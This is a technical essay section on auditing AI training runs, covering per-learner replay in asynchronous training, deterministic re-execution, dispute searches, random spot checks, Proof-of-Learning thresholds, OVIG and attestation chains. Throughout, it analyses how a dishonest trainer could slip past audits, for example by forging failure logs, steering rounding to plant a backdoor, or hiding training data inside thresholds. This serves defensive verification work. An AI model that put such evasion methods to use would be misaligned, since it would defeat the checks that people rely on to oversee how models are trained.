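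### Checking one learner at a time

SWIFT's replacement machine recomputes its own work without making the others repeat theirs, and an auditor can treat a learner in the same way. Let L_a be a learner's training state at its local step a. Its state at a later step b is

L_b = R(L_a, D, z, M),

where R is the declared training rule, D is the sequence of batches between the two steps, z the random seeds, and M the merged fragments that arrived in between, each with its arrival step. Between two arrivals, the learner works entirely alone. The other learners influence it only through M, so an auditor who has those fragments can leave the other learners switched off. Neither the SWIFT paper nor the Decoupled DiLoCo paper proposes this as an audit, but it follows from how the two systems work.

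Suppose an auditor wants to check learner 3 from local step 48,000 to 48,024, in a run where one fragment arrives at each step:

1. The auditor loads the learner's saved state at step 48,000 and checks it against the trainer's commitment.
2. The auditor fetches the 24 batches and the 24 merged fragments. Together, the fragments take up as much space as one copy of the model.
3. The auditor runs the 24 steps and loads each fragment at the logged step.
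4. Whenever the learner originally sent a fragment to the syncer, the auditor compares the recomputed fragment with the logged one, or with its hash.

The auditor checks the merges separately, using the learners' fragments and the syncer's own state. Merging is a simple computation by comparison, and DeepMind's syncer does it on CPUs.

If every learner interval and every merge passes, and the state at the end of each piece matches the state at the start of the next, the whole history is admissible. A run with eight learners and 100,000 steps each, divided into intervals of 1,000 steps, has 800 pieces of learner work, which different auditors can check at the same time. Donaghy and colleagues propose a similar division for their synchronous run, with many independent auditors each certifying individual steps. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the total computation, but each auditor needs at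 most as many chips as a single learner, and perhaps fewer if there is time to spare.

When an interval passes, the merged fragments it used are still unverified, because the auditor took them as given. If learner 6 trained on a forbidden dataset, that data influenced learner 3 through the fragments, but learner 3's interval still passes.

Recoveries complicate the division, because after a failure, learner 3's next interval starts from a copy of another learner's state. The copy doesn't include a data position or random seeds, so the log has to record them.

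### How much the trainer has to store

In an illustrative run, eight learners train a model with 5 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, split into 24 equal fragments. The model takes up 10 gigabytes and each fragment about 417 megabytes. The run lasts 100,000 steps, and the syncer merges one fragment per step. If all eight learners take part in every merge, the syncer receives 800,000 fragments.

| What the trainer keeps | Approximate size |
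|---|---|
| Every fragment from every learner | 333 TB |
| Every merged fragment | 42 TB |
| The learners' weights and Adam values, every 1,000 steps | 40 TB |
| Vector clocks, token counts and step counts | 0.4 GB |
| A 32-byte hash of every fragment from every learner | 26 MB |

The estimates allow four bytes for each of Adam's two running values in the saved states and eight bytes for each number in the clocks and counts.

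The schedule takes hardly any space, and the hashes take even less. But to replay learner 3, the auditor needs the actual merged fragments. If the trainer kept only hashes, someone has to regenerate the fragments by running all eight learners from the last checkpoint, because every merge used fragments from all of them. Storing the merged fragments would take 42 terabytes, but it would let the auditor check one learner at a time.

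The regenerated tensors also have to match the originals exactly if the auditor has only hashes to compare, because changing a single bit of a fragment produces an unrelated hash. The auditor can't tell from a mismatch whether the cause was a rounding difference or a forbidden dataset. With the original fragment, the auditor could measure how far the recomputed one is from it and accept a small difference.

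Compression can reduce the storage needed. Decoupled DiLoCo can compress the learners' changes from 16 bits per value to 4 before merging them, which raised the validation loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%. Because the merge uses the compressed changes, the trainer could store these in about 83 terabytes instead of storing the full fragments.

Computing hashes also takes time. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the data, weights, gradients and optimiser values at every step, which took about 6 seconds per step. This was 5% of the step time on one eight-chip machine and 21% on six such machines, because training got faster while hashing didn't. They attribute the delay to moving data from the chips to ordinary memory. Decoupled DiLoCo already copies each learner's model to ordinary memory after every step, so hashing one fragment there might slow training less, though nobody seems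 to have measured this.

### When the trainer writes the log

The main objection to relying on replay is that the trainer writes the log. Replay will usually expose a wrong batch or read version, but it can't expose a false entry that leaves the computation unchanged. Suppose the trainer excludes learner 5 from 200 merges because it did badly on a secret test, and logs a network failure each time. The replay excludes learner 5 from the same merges and reproduces the weights exactly.

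DeepMind's team invented schedules of failures, called synthetic tapes, for legitimate experiments and trained real models under them. This suggests that a dishonest trainer could easily write a tape in advance with failures at convenient moments, train under it, and then present it as a record of what went wrong. The run would replay perfectly because the training did follow the tape. This is an inference from how the replay mode works, as the paper does not consider dishonest trainers.

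A trainer can partly answer the objection by publishing hashes of the log during the run, which prevents a later search for a different schedule or a substitute batch that would hide a violation. However, the hashes don't show that the logged events took place. A trainer could write the log in advance and publish its hashes hour by hour. A trainer could also secretly finish the run a month early, spend that month searching for substitutes, and then publish the hashes as if the run were in progress.

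Records kept by other parties are harder to fake. *PeerReview* (2007), a system for exposing faulty machines in a network, keeps a secure record of the messages each machine sends and receives, and uses it to check whether the machine behaved like a reference version of its program. The method requires that correct machines behave deterministically, that machines can sign messages, and that a correct machine checks each of the others from time to time. In asynchronous training, a learner can meet the first requirement only if the record specifies when each fragment arrived.

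A run shared between several companies might meet all three. If the syncer's owner logs that a partner's fragment arrived too late for a merge, the partner's own record shows when the fragment left. The two companies may still disagree about how long it spent on the network. But a trainer who owns all the machines also holds all the keys, and there may be no correct machine to do the checking. An auditor would then need an observer outside the trainer's control, such as a hardware witness on the network.

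## Making re-execution exact and settling disputes

A complete schedule log records which weights each machine read, but it doesn't guarantee that an auditor's chips will produce the same numbers. Computers round after almost every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

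Real hardware keeps more digits, but the last ones behave the same way. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in that order gives about 23.3828144, while adding the 0.2 second gives 23.3828125. Rounding to 16 bits then widens the gap, giving 23.390625 and 23.375.

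Such differences make hashes useless for comparison, and allowing a tolerance means deciding how large an honest error may be. Several research groups have tried to avoid that decision by making re-execution exact.

### Where the differences come from

A GPU, the type of chip most models train on, splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial results. According to *DASH* (2026), a paper on making attention repeatable, matrix multiplication can vary between runs only if several groups of threads share a single sum. Large training batches rarely need such sharing, so switching it off reduces speed only slightly. Operations that process each number separately, such as activation functions, always give the same result.

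Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, is harder to control. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that its backward pass often lets threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Chips also add up gradients and partial results over a network, and the communication library chooses the order of these additions based on the message size, the number of chips and the connections between them. An auditor who replays a learner on four chips instead of eight may therefore get different weights, even if each setup gives the same result every time.

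Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism on a single machine from reproducibility, which means getting the same result on different hardware. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random numbers can differ as well. Srivastava and colleagues gave five types of GPU the same seed and found that a standard random-number function gave the same output on all of them only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers.

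Merging the learners' fragments in DiLoCo-type training also involves a sum. If the syncer adds fragments as they arrive, the log has to record the order of arrival. This record would be unnecessary if the syncer always added fragments in order of learner number. This is an inference, because none of these papers consider asynchronous merges.

### What determinism costs

Peigné and colleagues measured how much training slows when it must produce the same result every time on the same hardware. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with each GPU storing a slice of the weights. Making training deterministic lengthened each step by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Matrix multiplication accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of the slowdown, and network communication for almost none.

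Most of the slowdown comes from attention, whose backward pass takes 23–82% longer in deterministic mode. The slowdown increases with text length. Peigné and colleagues report that the scheduling method in *DASH* makes the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. That maximum speedup would reduce an 82% slowdown to about 42%.

Exact re-execution remains unsolved for tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and then add their partial results. For messages above 128 megabytes, the fast way of adding these results inside a server isn't deterministic. The two deterministic alternatives that Peigné and colleagues tested lose 64% and 89% of the bandwidth. They estimate that the faster one could make each training step 6–10% longer, although much of the delay might disappear if the chips compute while they communicate. They haven't measured this in a full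 training run, and they propose writing a special routine to add the results deterministically.

Other developers report similar overhead for repeating a run on the same setup. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. So the overhead of determinism seems acceptable at scale, at least for a developer repeating its own computation, though an outside auditor may not have the same chips.

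### Logging rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let the trainer and the auditor use different GPUs. Both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between chips begin in the last bits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them. They remain when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

For example, suppose the trainer and auditor both round to whole numbers. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs "down", and the auditor also rounds down to 2. But copying every rounding direction would cause new mismatches. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor gets 3.0001, copying "up" would take the auditor to 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for results near a rounding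 boundary, such as 2.5, and logs "ignore" for all others.

The trainer also hashes the weights at regular intervals and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. If a client suspects a violation, the audit proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor repeats the training, follows the rounding log and builds a second tree.
2. The two parties compare roots. If they match, the audit ends.
3. If the roots differ, the parties compare the hashes for the left halves of their trees. A match means that the first disagreement lies in the right half; otherwise, it lies in the left half.
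4. They repeat this inside the chosen half until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints, where they agree on the first and disagree on the second.

Each comparison halves the range, so a run with 1,024 checkpoints takes ten comparisons. A judge with little computing power then only has to repeat the training between the last checkpoint the parties agree on and the first one they dispute. The hashes in this system cover the weights but not the optimiser state, so the parties could agree on a checkpoint and still disagree about the momentum. Hashing the full training state would prevent this.

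The researchers tested three types of NVIDIA GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned a version of the language model GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly in every pairing. Logging and rounding increased the trainer's time by 20–40% and the auditor's by 30–70%.

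The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step after compression, which would come to 2 terabytes over 100,000 steps. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer had to log the others too because nobody could tell in advance which values would need correcting.

A dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could choose which way some results round. If n results lie close enough to a rounding boundary, the trainer can pick from 2ⁿ different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives little room for planting a specific backdoor, because all of these models come from the declared data and settings. In their measurements, changing the GPU moved the final weights less than 1% as far as changing the order of the data did. They leave a full analysis of this attack, and distributed training, to future work.

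### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

A judge who repeats even one training step of a large model needs enough memory for the whole training state. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work further. A client gives the same job to two or more companies, and a judge with modest hardware settles any disagreement. In an audit, one of these companies would be the trainer, and another would be an auditor with enough chips to repeat the run. The judge accepts the correct result if either is honest, but may accept a wrong one if both are dishonest.

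The search first finds the step where the two parties diverged. Each party sends the referee hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints spread over the run. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the parties rerun only the interval before it, hashing 20 checkpoints inside that interval. They repeat this until the interval is a single step. In total, the reruns repeat less than 6% of the original training. Arun and colleagues chose this over binary search because sending up to 100 short hashes at once is quicker than exchanging them one by one.

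The second phase looks inside that step. A training step consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications, whose outputs become inputs to later ones. Each party lists the operators in a fixed order, with hashes of all their inputs and outputs. The checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over this list, so neither party can change its account between the two phases. The referee finds the first operator on which the lists differ, and then:

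- If the lists name different operators or connections, the referee checks the declared model.
- If an input differs, the referee checks where it came from. An input from the starting checkpoint needs a Merkle proof, and an input from an earlier operator has to match that operator's output, on which both parties already agree.
- If only an output differs, the referee recomputes that operator.

Recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model.

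The method works only if honest parties get identical numbers, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library of reproducible operators called RepOps. Its matrix multiplication computes different entries of the result in parallel but always adds the terms of each entry in the same order. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the older T4.

The 2025 version of the library runs on a single GPU and in 32-bit arithmetic, because it depends on all chips following the same rounding standard. Fixing the order of operations can still help when a model stores its weights in 16 bits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) converts such weights to 32 bits before multiplying and reports identical outputs from a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, though its tests did not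 include training.

### Exact replay on larger models

Since 2024, exact replay has reached models with billions of parameters. The table shows the main results, with running time relative to each method's own baseline:

| Work | Model and task | Hardware that should give identical results | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2–1.4× |
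| Arun and colleagues | 8 billion, fine-tuning | Different NVIDIA GPUs, used singly | 2.3× |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion, pre-training | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8× |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion, 200 training steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 1.1–1.6× |

The time range for Rhyner and colleagues covers three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, at the larger input sizes they tested. Rhyner and colleagues also supply the figure for Donaghy and colleagues, and add that nobody has reported replaying that run on a different number of chips, although its design allows it. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) exactly replayed 2,100 steps of partial fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Partial fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed.

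Rhyner and colleagues worked with 4-bit numbers, where fixing the order of addition isn't enough because AMD's and NVIDIA's chips round intermediate results differently. Their method avoids rounding during the sum, so every order gives the same answer. In the format they use, the numbers in a sum are whole multiples of a common unit, so a 32-bit accumulator can add them exactly as long as their absolute values sum to less than 2²⁴ units. This condition held for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication outputs they examined in training on web text. The software checks the condition with a quick upper estimate and recomputes any output that might not meet it with a slower, exact method.

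All weights and optimiser values then matched across the two makes of chip. With the manufacturers' standard 4-bit routines, the training loss on web text differed by a median of 0.75% and by as much as 13%. In a separate test on AMD chips, the team changed the number or arrangement of GPUs four times during a run without altering a single bit. This would let an auditor replay a learner on fewer chips than the trainer used. But the tests ran for only 200 steps on at most four GPUs, and none of the training was asynchronous.

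### Searching an asynchronous run

Both dispute methods assume that each step starts from the result of the step before. In an asynchronous run, work on different machines overlaps, so the parties first have to agree on a sequence to search. The procedure below is an inference from the two methods and not something that either team proposed:

1. The trainer commits to the schedule log before the dispute, and both parties use it.
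2. They arrange all updates and merges in one sequence, placing each after everything whose result it used. When several could come next, they take the one from the lowest-numbered machine.
3. The auditor repeats the run. For each item i in the sequence, both parties compute h_i, a hash of the resulting weights and optimiser values, and extend a chain, c_i = H(c_{i−1}, h_i).
4. They search for the first position at which their chains differ.

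Any sequence that respects the logged dependencies works, because events that didn't influence each other can swap places without changing any result. With a single parameter server, the server's numbering provides the sequence. Binary search over a million updates takes about 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If the parties split the range into 100 parts each time, as Verde allows, they need three rounds.

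The parties have to compare the chains, not the separate results. Suppose learners A and B each take two steps before a merge, in the sequence A1, B1, A2, B2, merge, and the trainer cheated in A1. The parties disagree about A1, A2 and the merge, but agree about B1 and B2. A binary search over separate results might check B1, find agreement, and settle on A2. But both parties computed A2 correctly from their own versions of A1, so the referee would find no error there. The chain value at B1 includes the result of A1, so the chains differ at B1 and the search moves back to A1.

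Hashing after every update would be slow. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor to hash the weights and optimiser values of an 8-billion-parameter model, so a million hashes would take about 174 days. The parties can instead hash consistent snapshots at longer intervals, find the first one that differs, and build the chain only for the interval before it. Each snapshot must include updates in transit and any older weights that later updates will read. With a maximum staleness of 3, for example, a parameter server's snapshot needs the latest four versions of the weights.

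At the end of the search, the referee needs both the weights that the machine read and the weights that its update changed. In the earlier one-weight model, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient equals the weight. The parties agree that the first update reduced the weight from 1.0 to 0.90, and according to the log, the second machine read 1.0. The correct result is therefore 0.90 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.80, but the dishonest party claims 0.81. A referee given only the 0.90 would also use it for the gradient, get 0.90 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.81 and rule against the honest party.

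A complete question to the referee therefore includes the random seed and hashes of the weights that were read, the weights to be updated, the optimiser's values and the batch. The answer is the hash of the result. In Verde's second phase, the operators that compute the gradient would take the weights that were read, while the optimiser's operators would take the weights to be updated. For a DiLoCo merge, the question must specify all the inputs to the merge. For Hogwild!-type training, it must specify the exact mixture of weights that the processor read, which the trainer would have to save.

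The referee can decide whether the trainer computed an update correctly under the logged schedule, but not whether the log records the schedule that actually ran. The trainer can therefore lose a dispute because of an honest mistake in a logged read version. If the trainer deliberately withheld newer weights from a machine and logged a network delay, the two chains would match, and there would be no dispute for the referee to settle.

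## Re-executing a random sample of updates

The dispute procedures need an auditor who has the resources to repeat the whole run. An auditor with fewer resources can recompute a few randomly chosen updates and use them to estimate how much of the rest of the run was reported honestly.

Suppose a fraction f of the updates is false, and the auditor recomputes q updates picked at random. Each check misses the false updates with probability 1 − f, so the probability of finding at least one is about

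1 − (1 − f)^q.

| False updates | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so if 1% of the updates are false, 300 checks work as well for ten million updates as for 100,000. Sampling suits a customer who suspects a provider of skipping work, because the provider has to skip a lot of it to save much money. It is much weaker support for a claim that no forbidden data entered the weights. If a trainer used forbidden data in 500 of 100,000 updates, 300 checks would expose it 78% of the time. If the trainer needed only one update, 300 checks would expose it about 0.3% of the time, and a 95% chance of exposing it would take 95,000 checks.

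An auditor can expose a false update only with a check that includes that update. The false update changes every later state of the model, but the auditor recomputes each later update from the recorded state just before it, so those updates pass.

Trainers rarely save every state, so auditors usually have to check whole intervals between checkpoints. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 updates are false and the trainer saved a checkpoint every 100 updates. If the false updates are scattered at random, about 63% of the intervals contain at least one, and an auditor who checks three intervals at random has a 95% chance of finding a false update. If the trainer packed them all into ten intervals, that chance falls to 3%.

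These figures hold only if the trainer can't predict the sample and recomputing a false update always exposes it. If the auditor's tolerance is so loose that only one false update in ten exceeds it, the chance that 300 checks detect a run with 1% false updates falls from 95% to 26%.

### Saved checkpoints and a distance threshold

The basic method for checking part of a training run comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model someone else was claiming, and model owners to be able to trust work done on other people's machines. It works like this:

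1. The trainer saves the weights every k updates, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples.
2. The trainer encrypts this record so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The auditor checks that the first weights look random, or that they come with a valid proof of their own.
4. The auditor loads a saved checkpoint, W_t, and repeats the next k updates with the recorded batches.
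5. The auditor accepts the interval if the result is within a distance δ of the recorded W_{t+k}.

The third step is quite sensitive. For two image classifiers, a statistical test could distinguish the weights from random ones after an average of seven updates for one model and a single update for the other.

Jia and colleagues mention choosing intervals at random, but their algorithm checks the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. They argue that updates from honest training tend to be small and that shortcuts are easier to detect in large updates. This saves work, but the sampling formula no longer applies because a trainer can predict which intervals the auditor will re-execute.

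*Proof-of-Learning* shows why the auditor compares short intervals and not just the final weights. The researchers repeated the training of a small image classifier with the same initial weights, data and batch order. They measured the error as the distance between the repeated run's weights and the original's, divided by the distance between two independently trained models. This error was 0.001 after one update and 0.955 after all 78,000, which is almost as far apart as unrelated models. Using deterministic operations reduced the final error only to 0.569. The threshold δ therefore has to be larger than the honest error over one interval and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was often enough to leave room for such a threshold.

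A distance reduces millions or billions of differences to one number, so several different checkpoints may fall within the same threshold, as Thudi and colleagues point out. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) cite later work that got proofs accepted without doing the claimed training. This implies that a threshold wide enough for honest trainers may also let dishonest ones pass.

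Jia and colleagues did not test asynchronous updates, and their analysis assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) restates the formal definition of a valid proof, which makes the same assumption. A stale update, which is computed from older weights, therefore fits the definition only if the saved state includes those weights. Jia and colleagues also describe a plan for untrusted machines, in which each machine trains for a few steps and then synchronises. This is much like what a DiLoCo learner does between merges, so the method could apply there without an older version of the weights.

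### What an unknown schedule does to the threshold

If the auditor knows the current weights, the batch and the largest permitted staleness, but not which version of the weights the machine read, a fair threshold must accept the result computed from any permitted version. The bound below is an original, unpublished analysis of the worst case under plain gradient descent.

Let η be the learning rate, s the largest staleness and G the greatest length a gradient can have. Let L be the smoothness constant, which means that moving the weights by a distance x changes the gradient by at most Lx. Then:

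1. One update moves the weights by at most ηG.
2. Any two permitted read versions are at most s updates apart, so the distance between them is at most sηG.
3. The gradients at those two versions differ by at most LsηG.
4. The update multiplies the gradient by η, so two honest results for the same update differ by at most Lsη²G.

With L = 10, s = 8, η = 0.01 and G = 1, the difference can reach 0.008. A full step is at most 0.01 long, so the threshold would have to be 80% of the longest possible step. An auditor who computed the expected result from the current weights would then accept a machine that did no work whenever the true gradient was shorter than 0.8. With a staleness of 10, the auditor would always accept such a machine.

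Real runs will usually stay well below the bound, because reaching it would require recent updates to all push in the same direction and the gradient to change as fast as possible along that direction. The earlier one-weight model does reach it. In that model, L, s and G are all 1 and η is 0.1, so the bound is 0.01, which equals the gap between the two honest results, 0.80 and 0.81.

The bound is Lsη as a share of the longest step, so it shrinks with the learning rate. At η = 0.0001, the threshold in the example would be only 0.8% of the longest step. But the auditor still has to choose a value for L, which is hard to calculate for a large neural network. Clipping gradients guarantees a value for G but not for L. The bound also doesn't apply to Adam, which rescales the change to each weight.

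The problem is worse when the auditor checks a whole interval. In the example, each update can add 0.008 to the gap between two honest histories, and the existing gap can also grow by 10% per update because the gradients are computed at different weights. After ten updates the gap can reach about 0.127, but ten updates can move the weights by at most 0.1. An auditor whose tolerance covered every possible schedule would therefore accept an interval in which no training took place.

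If the trainer logs which version of the weights each machine read, the auditor can compute the gradient at the same weights the machine used. The distance in the second step becomes zero, and the threshold needs to cover only rounding. The saved state then has to include the older versions, up to nine of them here, or 234 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion weights. The trainer must also commit to the log before the auditor picks the sample.

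### A boundary measured on honest runs

*OVIG*, a protocol for auditing a provider that trains models for customers, compares gradients instead of weights. An audit committee reruns an interval of training and computes the gradient at both its own final weights and the provider's, using the same batch. It compares the two gradients weight by weight, so the threshold does not have to be a single distance.

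Equally large errors in the weights can matter more or less depending on their direction. The more steeply the loss curves in the direction of the error, the more the gradient changes. The committee also looks at 23 percentiles of the differences, both absolute and relative, instead of adding them up, because a sum could hide a large change to a small group of weights.

Before training starts, somebody has to measure how much honest results differ. *OVIG* repeated training steps on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recorded the largest difference for each sampled weight. The percentiles of these differences form the boundary, which *OVIG* multiplied by three for audits. Even without this safety factor, a boundary measured on the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. The highest false rejection rate was 1.1%, when *OVIG* applied a boundary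 measured on one dataset to another, with the safety factor included.

The team then tested providers who used only nine-tenths of a batch, altered the inputs, computed at lower precision or applied a stale gradient. Checking against the boundary detected all four changes in four language or image models. In a harder test, a provider who knew the boundary tried to change selected predictions while staying inside it. In a 4-billion-parameter language model, the provider changed 86% of the selected predictions when there was no check and none when the boundary was enforced.

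When the team replaced the boundary with a plain distance threshold, as in proof-of-learning, attacks on the language model succeeded 0% of the time with intervals of one step, 31% with 400 steps and 100% with 2,000. An image classifier was vulnerable 60% of the time even with one-step intervals. The team that ran these comparisons also designed the boundary, but the results are consistent with the general problem that longer intervals need looser thresholds.

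After the provider commits to its records, a hash of those commitments and a public random value determine which intervals are checked. The random value doesn't exist until after the provider commits, so the provider can't try out different records to get a convenient sample. Each committee member repeats the training in the chosen intervals, and the majority decides the result, so the method fails if most members are dishonest. Members also have to see the data in the intervals they check.

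In the team's main cost estimate, a provider trains for a million steps and a committee of five checks 25 of the 500 intervals. This requires 14.3% extra computation, and the provider stores 46 gibibytes instead of the 91 tebibytes needed to keep every step. These figures are for training only 25 million of the model's weights. By the sampling formula, the committee has a 93% chance of exposing a provider who falsified one interval in ten, but a 5% chance if the provider falsified only one.

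The provider also pays a deposit and loses some or all of it if the committee rejects the work, so even a low chance of detection can deter cheating. The team estimates that a deposit of about $493 would suffice when the committee checks 5% of the intervals, and $2,436 when it checks 1%. A deposit may deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but a developer hiding a serious violation, or a state, might gain far more from cheating than any deposit could cover.

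*OVIG* does not support asynchronous training. It assumes a single sequence of states and counts a stale update as a violation. Its test with stale gradients is still useful for judging thresholds. Staleness produced differences averaging about 8,000 times the boundary for one image classifier and more than 2 million times for an image generator, far larger than the effect of rounding. An honest asynchronous trainer would fail such an audit, and widening the boundary enough to accept unknown schedules would probably also accept most of the violations.

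An untested extension of the protocol would add the read versions to each interval's records and the older weights to its starting state. The trainer would have to commit to the schedule during or after training, whereas *OVIG* publishes the batch order in advance.

### Replaying updates during training

In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the trainer's own machines replay updates during training, so the auditor only has to check the resulting record, the signed chain of fingerprints described earlier. After recording an update's fingerprints, the program that writes the chain uses a hash of them to decide at random whether to challenge the update. The chance was 1% in the main tests. To challenge an update, the program restores the earlier state, runs the declared update function again and compares the results.

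Because the fingerprints are fixed before the random challenges are chosen, the trainer can't cheat only on updates that will escape a challenge. The auditor also registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure, so the trainer can't keep restarting until the random checks miss the cheating.

The update function has to be sealed, meaning it can read only the declared inputs. Liu and Sharma use the compiled version of the training step, which standard software can export as a self-contained program. They also measure the program's size, because without a size limit a trainer could hide a dataset inside it and declare an innocent batch.

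Hashing all the weights after every update would be slow, so the fingerprint uses a sketch. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the much smaller result. If this reduces a row of 4,096 weights to 41 numbers, then in exact arithmetic, a trainer who changes 41 or fewer weights in that row will always change the sketch.

This guarantee is very weak against false updates that alter only a few weights. When the program challenges an update, it compares the sketch, all the optimiser values and one randomly chosen weight. If a false update altered only 42 of 2 billion weights and left the sketch intact, the chance of picking one of them would be about 2 in 100 million. The formal bound in the paper allows for this case. Ordinary training on undeclared data alters nearly every weight, so a challenge should almost always expose it. The chance of detection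 then depends mainly on how often the program issues challenges. If it challenges 1% of updates, a single false update goes undetected 99% of the time, but the chance that 300 false updates all go undetected is only 5%.

The experiments roughly support this. Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and replaced training text. When they changed as much text as earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour, they detected the changes almost every time. They spread the changes evenly over the run, which gives random challenges a good chance of finding one. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch, but the sketch differed measurably in every case they plotted.

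The system's main advantage is its speed. In a reference run with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Part of the saving comes from recovering the old weights when needed, by subtracting the latest change from the new weights, instead of storing them. An auditor can check the chain on a single processor core as it arrives, without storing all of it.

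But the fast version still relies on the obfuscated attestation program that supervises the replay on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma did not get a full professional security audit of it. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, which failed to forge a convincing record in eight hours, but this is only mildly reassuring.

Liu and Sharma did not test asynchronous updates either. Their paper uses "asynchronous" only to describe copying data and writing proofs in the background. The protocol also requires each update to start from the output of the one before. But it allows any self-contained update function, so a parameter server could probably still use it by including the recent versions of the weights in the training state and the read version in the batch record.

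The chain already contains fingerprints of the older versions, so the main extra requirement would be memory. For a model with 2 billion parameters at two bytes each, nine versions take up 36 gigabytes, compared with 4 for one version. A DiLoCo-type run would need a separate chain for each learner, with further records linking the chains at every merge. Both designs are inferences from the protocol, and the overheads measured in synchronous runs may not apply to them.

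### Looking for traces of the data

Choi and colleagues found a way to check every part of a training run without repeating it. Their method tests whether the model has seen the declared data, and relies on the order in which the trainer used that data.

The trainer first has to commit to that order. If d_1 to d_a are the documents and r is a number the trainer picks, the random seed for the run is

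s = H(H(d_1), ..., H(d_a), r).

The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document produces a completely different order. This makes it hard for a trainer to find another dataset that would account for the same weights, because it would have to do so in the order set by its own seed. The number r lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data.

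The second part of the method uses a temporary kind of overfitting. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d.

A higher M means the model does better on the document than on comparable text it hasn't seen. On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document, then gradually fell. If M doesn't rise for the declared data at the right checkpoint, the trainer may have invented the checkpoint or trained on something else.

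The size of the effect also helps estimate how much declared data the trainer skipped. Suppose the change in M between two checkpoints falls below a certain level for 10% of held-out documents, but for only 1% of documents the model has trained on. If the trainer skipped half of the declared documents, the change would fall below that level for about 5.5% of them. The auditor divides this observed share by 10% to get an upper limit on the share of data skipped, which is 55% in this case.

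Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They simulated trainers who left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. The test used only 1% of the training data and consistently distinguished these segments from an honest one. The overfitting effect also appeared in published models with up to 1 billion parameters and was clearer in larger models. The new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any segments the auditor re-executes.

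The test can't detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to look for. When the researchers added 5% code or 50% more web text to a segment, the overfitting results looked normal. Re-executing the segment exposed the addition. The weights had also moved unusually far, which could help an auditor choose which segments to examine. But a modest addition to a few segments would escape both checks. According to Choi and colleagues, the method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden behaviours planted with small amounts of data. The overfitting effect also seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

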